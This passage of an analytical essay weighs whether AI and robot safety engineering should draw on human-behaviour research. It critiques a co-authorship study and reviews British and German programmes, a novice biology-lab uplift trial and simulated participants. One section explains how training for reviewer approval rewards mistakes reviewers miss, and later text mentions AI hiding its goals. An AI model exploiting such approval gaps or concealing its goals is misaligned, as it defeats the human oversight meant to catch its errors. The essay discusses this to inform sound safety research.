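
If the same people had paired up at random, about half of the co-authorship links would have been within a group. On these figures, researchers chose co-authors from their own group much more often than that.

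### How far the mixed authors qualify the result

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. The calculation above does not include a mixed group, yet the published percentages fit it almost exactly.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this can't be right given how they label authors. An author whose papers contain only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because the shared paper would have to meet both conditions. If mixed authors were left out, homophily would therefore be 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller must have put mixed authors on one side or the other, presumably according to which keywords each author used more. A researcher who has published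 on both reward hacking and bias could then count as a safety researcher, and her papers with other safety researchers would count as evidence of a divide.

The labelling method itself also creates some homophily. Two people who have written all their papers together have the same keywords, so they always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct for the problem. A better test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

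On the other hand, an author can easily be labelled mixed without combining the two fields, because a single keyword is enough. The ethics list includes "misinformation", so a safety researcher who tests whether a model spreads misinformation could count as mixed without ever having worked with an ethicist. This becomes more likely the more someone publishes, which helps explain why 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers were mixed, compared with 18 per cent of all authors.

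The 83.1 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how separate the two communities are, and the 51 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many people connect them. The share of mixed papers, about one in ten, depends on fewer assumptions and still suggests that most work stays within one community.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results count authors.) When they randomly shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most chains in this network pass through a few prolific authors regardless of field, so the concentration is weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics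 is fragile.

The distances between researchers also suggest a modest divide. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. This was lower than the 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers, but higher than the 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers.

The study has a more basic limitation as a measure of how often engineers work with people who study human behaviour. It compares safety research with ethics research, which includes a good deal of computer science. Two programmers who invent a mathematical test for fairness, for example, would count as ethics researchers. None of the twelve conferences specialises in robotics or human factors, so the study would probably miss a team like the one that measured pain thresholds in Mainz.

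### Institutions built to bridge the gap

Disciplines that are brought together may still work separately. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) distinguishes *multidisciplinary* research, in which disciplines work independently on a common problem, from *interdisciplinary* research, in which they collaborate from the start. The Mainz experiment was interdisciplinary in this sense, because robotics experts helped physicians choose where to press before anyone took a measurement.

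The Assuring Autonomy International Programme studied how to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe. Ward worked there before he described the split between the two AI safety communities. The programme ran from 2018 to 2023 on £12 million from the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists 26 demonstration projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers, and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. The programme also trained more than 1,000 people. A £10 million Centre for Assuring Autonomy has succeeded it.

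Britain also spent £33 million on the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. The universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London shared its hub, which coordinated six research groups elsewhere. The programme aimed to develop systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Engineers can work on the first part, but the second depends on what people believe. People sometimes trust a machine too much, as they did with the evacuation robot in Georgia.

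In April 2024, 38 people met for several days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, for a seminar on the safety of autonomous systems. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, call the seminar's perspective interdisciplinary, but the fields they list are avionics, automotive engineering, machine learning, simulation, testing and safety engineering. The participants, who included people from the US National Transportation Safety Board and Waymo, also discussed ethics and law.

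The seminar produced summaries of its discussions and a list of open questions. One summary is directly relevant to the UN's careful driver. The participants thought comparing a car with a human driver might work well after a crash, but doubted that anyone could build a complete model of such a driver to approve cars beforehand. They also thought an average crash rate was not enough, because a car could be safer overall while moving risk from one group of people to another.

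IASEAI is an attempt to connect the fields. Bo and colleagues' interviewees valued it, but one said the opportunities for contact "didn't quite work this year", and another said the safety groups had the "money and presence".

AI companies have their own researchers studying people. Waymo's work on driver behaviour, some of it with the universities of Leeds and Delft, is the most developed example among the cases here. Bo and colleagues say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated until very recently on what their models can do, and paid less attention to how people use them. They cite two examples of newer work, a 2025 study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT and a 2026 study of how AI affects people's learning of skills. Companies have data on real use that few universities can match, but they also have a commercial interest in the results.

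The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a research agenda for cognitive scientists. Bo and colleagues criticise the institute's Alignment Project for describing its grants in technical terms, which they think discourages people who study human behaviour from applying. The project does not fit this criticism well, because it invites work on human judges.

### Whether these institutions changed practice

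Most of the evidence comes from the institutions or their funders. The University of York says its projects influenced changes to regulation and policy. Lloyd's Register Foundation credits John McDermid, the director of the successor centre, with helping to influence international politics on AI, for example by reviewing a British government paper on frontier AI. In a brochure from the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (2024), the impact director says the programme has shown how autonomous systems can improve lives.

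These claims may be true, but the figures mostly measure the programmes' output. A contribution to a regulatory publication is closer to a change in practice than a journal paper is, but it does not show that a company built anything differently. Even if a regulator adopted a new rule, someone would have to check whether it would have done so without the programmes.

An outside evaluation could have examined this, but TAS was not among its eight detailed case studies, which covered subjects from clean air to space weather. TAS was funded through the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million scheme meant to support more work across disciplines and run by UKRI, the national research funding body. Technopolis evaluated the fund in several phases and gathered more than 750 contributions through interviews, surveys and workshops.

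The Dagstuhl participants thought that researchers could improve standards by joining the committees that write them. They had seen engineers' interests conflict with companies' interests on these committees. The Mainz pain measurements entered ISO/TS 15066 in roughly this way, through committee members who had helped plan the experiment. An evaluator can trace the specification's pressure limits back to those measurements, but York's count of 14 publications doesn't identify any requirement that can be traced in the same way.

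## The arguments for and against combining the disciplines

The record of these programmes does not show whether engineers should work more with people who study behaviour. Collaboration may have changed little because it has little to offer, or because standards take longer to change than a research grant lasts. People on both sides therefore rely on general arguments. Some of these arguments hold for robot arms and cars but not for AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and at least one holds only for such AI.

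### Tested and untested assumptions

Anyone who designs a machine to work near people, or to learn from them, makes assumptions, stated or not, about how people behave. Developers should do research on people because it can reveal some false assumptions before the machine hurts anyone.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument about language models. Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed and score each answer on its own, so they ignore changes in how the person uses the model and the later effects of each answer. For example, a programmer may accept a coding assistant's suggestions until a few turn out to be wrong, then check everything, then relax again as the assistant improves. An answer she likes now may also lead her to rely on the assistant too much later.

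The best reply is that engineers can often design a machine so that the assumption doesn't matter. A car that brakes reliably by itself doesn't need an attentive operator, and Bainbridge wanted this kind of automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. However, this may only replace one assumption with another. The car's engineers still have to consider how the driver behind will react, and Irving's debate procedure works only if the judges' error rate stays within a limit that somebody has to estimate.

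The argument applies to robots, vehicles and highly capable AI. It supports testing only the assumptions that a design can't avoid and that would do the most harm if they were false.

### Failures between person and machine

Some accidents happen even when every component of a machine works as designed and the person involved behaves much as people usually do. Testing the machine alone can't reveal these failures, so developers need to test it with people.

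In *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021) report that one discussion group broadly agreed that current methods for checking how people and autonomous systems work together are inadequate. They also cite research in which people took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated system. The minimum in UN Regulation 157 is ten seconds, which falls within that range, so a carmaker that tested only the car would not know how many drivers need more than ten seconds.

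The same problem occurs with software that only gives advice. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses programs that advise judges on whether to detain a defendant before trial. Suppose a program recommends detaining 30 per cent of defendants in each of two racial groups, and so passes a fairness test. A judge follows its advice for the first group, but in the second she also detains a tenth of the people it would release. She detains 37 per cent of the second group (30 + 0.1 × 70), and testing the program alone would not reveal the difference.

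Chen and colleagues consider the reply that this is a problem of organising work, which human factors specialists can solve once the developers have finished the model. That is reasonable for a robot arm, because a factory can move the bench or put up a fence. It is less convincing for a language model, because training affects how confident the model sounds, which affects when users check its work. A specialist who arrives after training can change the instructions to users but not the model.

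The argument applies to any system in which a person has a task. Nobody has to take over the driving in a driverless taxi, but the car still has to deal with pedestrians.

### Harms that engineers did not list

Testers look for the harms on their list, and asking the people who live or work with a machine should produce a better list, because they know things about their own lives that its engineers don't. Selbst and colleagues argue that computer scientists who choose a definition of fairness are also choosing whose problems count, and that the people subject to the technology usually "have little voice at all". Thieme and colleagues add that developers tend to be overconfident and to dismiss outsiders' views.

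Consultation can reveal a harm, but somebody also needs the authority to turn that knowledge into a requirement. Uber needed such a person. It already knew that people jaywalk, so consultation would have told it nothing new. Developers also choose whom to consult, and Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers may favour groups that already have access to them.

The case for consulting people is strongest for machines they already live with. A patient knows better than any engineer which visits from a care robot she would find humiliating. She has no special knowledge of whether a highly capable AI is hiding its goals, but she still has a claim to be heard on what those goals should be.

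### Trials that take longer than a model lasts

Running a trial with people and publishing the results takes months, and AI companies release new models in the meantime, so the results may describe models that few people still use. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Language models do well on written tests of biology, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. To find out whether the models would help such people in a real laboratory, researchers recruited 153 participants with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and 77,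 chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.059). The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Participants did not get GPT-5 until the 28th session or Claude Opus 4.1 until the 35th, so some of the models were out of date before the trial ended. The team warns against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

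One reply is that records of what people did can remain useful after the models are obsolete. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. This supports the objection with respect to the headline result, because bad advice may have held the novices back and newer models give less of it. But nobody could have identified this possible cause without the trial's records. The reanalysis doesn't show that novices would succeed with a 2026 model, since they would still have to do the work by hand.

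Some findings also depend more on people than on the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Better models could reduce both problems, but a benchmark whose questions come from experts would not reveal either.

This objection applies mainly to language models. A new version of a robot's software doesn't change how much force hurts a person's chest. The objection applies partly to cars, because an update that makes failures rarer may also make drivers less attentive.

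### Simulated participants

Researchers could keep up with new models more easily by replacing human participants with language models prompted to answer as people would. Several studies have compared these simulated participants with real ones.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compares LLM and human answers in an established survey experiment on how people judge accuracy. Hoq and Weninger turned each human observation into a prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 10, then ran the same statistical analysis on both sets of answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects and the factors that strengthened or weakened them varied from model to model.

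Engineers often need to know the size of an effect, and a simulation could get that wrong even if it correctly predicts that distracted people react more slowly. In the Tempe crash, the delay before the gaze alarm and the operator's reaction time could total at most 4 seconds. If a simulation put the reaction time at 1 second, an engineer would let the alarm wait 3 seconds. If operators actually needed 2.5 seconds to react, braking would begin 1.5 seconds too late.

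Researchers also differ in how they check a simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists methods including correlations with people's average ratings, formal statistical tests and qualitative comparisons. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same simulation. For example, if three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulated ones are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect although every simulated effect is three times too large.

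The range of experiments matters too. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) reports that Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American experiments with 105,165 participants in total. That is a lot of evidence for comparison, but it all comes from one country. According to the same paper, simulations are particularly limited when the prompt only names a social group and the model has no data from real members of it. Safety researchers would most like to simulate people missing from their experiments, such as the sick workers whom the Mainz doctors excluded, but they have the least data for checking those people's simulated answers.

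*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes using simulated participants more modestly, to help researchers prepare a study that real people will then take. Researchers read the model's reasoning to see whether people from different demographic groups would understand a question as intended. A pilot like this might have caught the uneven wording that Awad and colleagues criticised in Bigman and Gray's survey. *UnexpectedParrots* also notes concerns about simulating interviews, where the participant's own words are the finding.

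Simulating human participants with a model might help researchers improve their wording, guess the direction of an effect or decide which of several designs to test on people. It can't replace measurements of pain, reaction time or manual skill. It is also a poor substitute for studies of how people supervise AI, because human supervision is meant to provide a check that doesn't share the model's mistakes. In Carro's experiments, for example, debates helped people but misled a small model.

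### When approval no longer shows correctness

A more basic objection is that researchers may learn little from studies of today's users about supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. People's approval is useful only if they approve correct work more often than wrong work. Training for approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss, so as the AI improves, approval may stop being evidence that its work is correct, even if experiments with today's models found that it was.

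Suppose a fraction *c* of an AI's work is correct, and a reviewer approves a fraction *a* of the correct work and *b* of the wrong work. The chance that approved work is correct is

ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

If 80 per cent of an AI's work is correct, and reviewers approve 95 per cent of the correct work and 20 per cent of the incorrect work, then 95 per cent of the approved work is correct. If the AI's mistakes become as convincing as its correct work, reviewers approve 95 per cent of both, and only 80 per cent of the approved work is correct, the same share as before the review.

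*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. Scientists have often misjudged evidence. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in a substance that carried light waves, until experiments exposed the mistake. But a wrong safety assessment of a highly capable AI could lead to its release before anyone discovers the error. According to the paper, selecting and training better judges will probably not be enough.

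The same paper contains the best reply. Researchers can choose tasks that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, let non-experts supervise an AI on them, and have experts determine how often the non-experts were right to approve the AI's work. This measures *b* across a real gap in ability and shows which procedures keep it low. Researchers can also use completed research projects whose results the AI has never seen.

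These experiments can't include an AI that outperforms every expert, because nobody could grade its answers. Applying the results to such a system assumes that a procedure that works across one gap in ability also works across a larger one. The objection is therefore serious for highly capable AI, but it hardly affects the force limits for a robot arm or the braking of a car, because people can see a collision whether or not a reviewer approved the software.

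### Small, local and badly measured effects

An engineering requirement needs a figure that holds wherever people will use the machine. Many reported effects on people are small, differ from place to place or come from poor measurements, so they may not support such a figure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives this argument some support, citing psychology as a field where hypotheses are hard to verify and further research corrects mistakes less reliably than in physics.

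The novice trial shows how this can happen in a careful study. The team planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

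Researchers can learn more from the same participants by recording their progress. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure instead of looking for one yes-or-no answer. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, completion was more common in the AI group. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both slight harm and substantial help, but policymakers can use it to judge that a fivefold increase is unlikely for these models and users.

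Small effects may also matter when a system repeats them, as when a developer trains an AI on a million debate verdicts.

The objection applies to all kinds of machines. Psychology is also not the only field with bad measurement, as the disagreement between the Mainz and Magdeburg pain thresholds shows. Repeating such studies before their figures enter a standard would be a better response than leaving people out.

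### Abstraction traps

Another objection is that ideas from social science and ethics can be hard to turn into rules for engineers. These ideas are often general, while engineers need something precise. Making an idea precise can change its meaning, so engineers may end up with either nothing they can build or a rule that fails to capture the original idea.

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that translating ideas between fields is the main barrier to working across them. They quote a warning that philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to implement, while computer scientists working alone may implement an ethical theory wrongly. Their search covered only papers classed as computer science and ended in November 2023, so the review mostly reflects a technical view of the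 problem.

Selbst and colleagues describe five "abstraction traps", which are mistakes that designers make when they separate a technical problem from its social setting:

| Trap | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out people who affect the result | Guaranteeing that a risk score is fair without studying how judges use it |
| Portability | Moving a design to a setting with different habits | Exporting French generators to West Africa without considering how villages would share them |
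| Formalism | Treating a formula as the whole of a disputed idea | Using a numerical threshold for discrimination in hiring, when the law also asks whether the employer's test was necessary |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a technology changes the people around it | Installing hospital scanners that radiologists and technicians then fought to control |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer is a technology | Building a risk score before asking whether the court needs one |

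Designers could make the same mistakes with several machines in the earlier cases. The care robot's distress score may be an example of formalism, since it reduces a feeling to a number. An alarm has a ripple effect if drivers learn to ignore it.

Selbst and colleagues still recommend including at least one social element, such as an institution or a person's likely response, in whatever engineers model and test. Including everything would make the problem unmanageable. They also accept that some systems should not be built, as Calinescu and colleagues do when they allow a team to cancel its robot.

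This only partly answers the objection. No mathematical argument can decide between conflicting definitions of fairness, and a society may change its view after engineers have built one into software. The problem is greatest for ideas such as fairness, dignity and distress, whether in a care robot or a language model. It is smaller for physical limits, although people can also dispute how much pain an employer may impose.

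### Money and attention

Funders have limited money, and spending it on human studies leaves less for technical problems that would remain even if researchers understood people perfectly. Examples include whether an AI is hiding its goals and how training on easy tasks affects its behaviour on hard ones. Chen and colleagues discuss a related view, that alignment research should prioritise AI systems that act alone for long periods or deal mainly with other AI systems.

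Supporters of combining the disciplines reply that research on people complements technical work and does not replace it. This is true, but it doesn't help a funder who can afford only one of two projects. A better reply is that technical work already gets most of the attention. McKinlay and colleagues found that research on value alignment had concentrated on technical questions, and that work on which values to choose was rarer. Thieme and colleagues report that little funding was available for checking whether autonomous systems meet society's requirements, though researchers in most fields would like more money. Many researchers also can't easily switch between the two kinds of work. For example, a psychologist who loses a grant to study human judges is unlikely to start analysing the inside of a neural network.

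The objection is strongest for highly capable AI, especially if there is little time to solve the technical problems. In that case, funders should favour human studies whose results could change a technical design, such as measurements of how often reviewers miss an AI's mistakes. The objection is much weaker for robots and vehicles, because engineers can't calculate a pain threshold, or how long a driver needs to take back control, without data from people.
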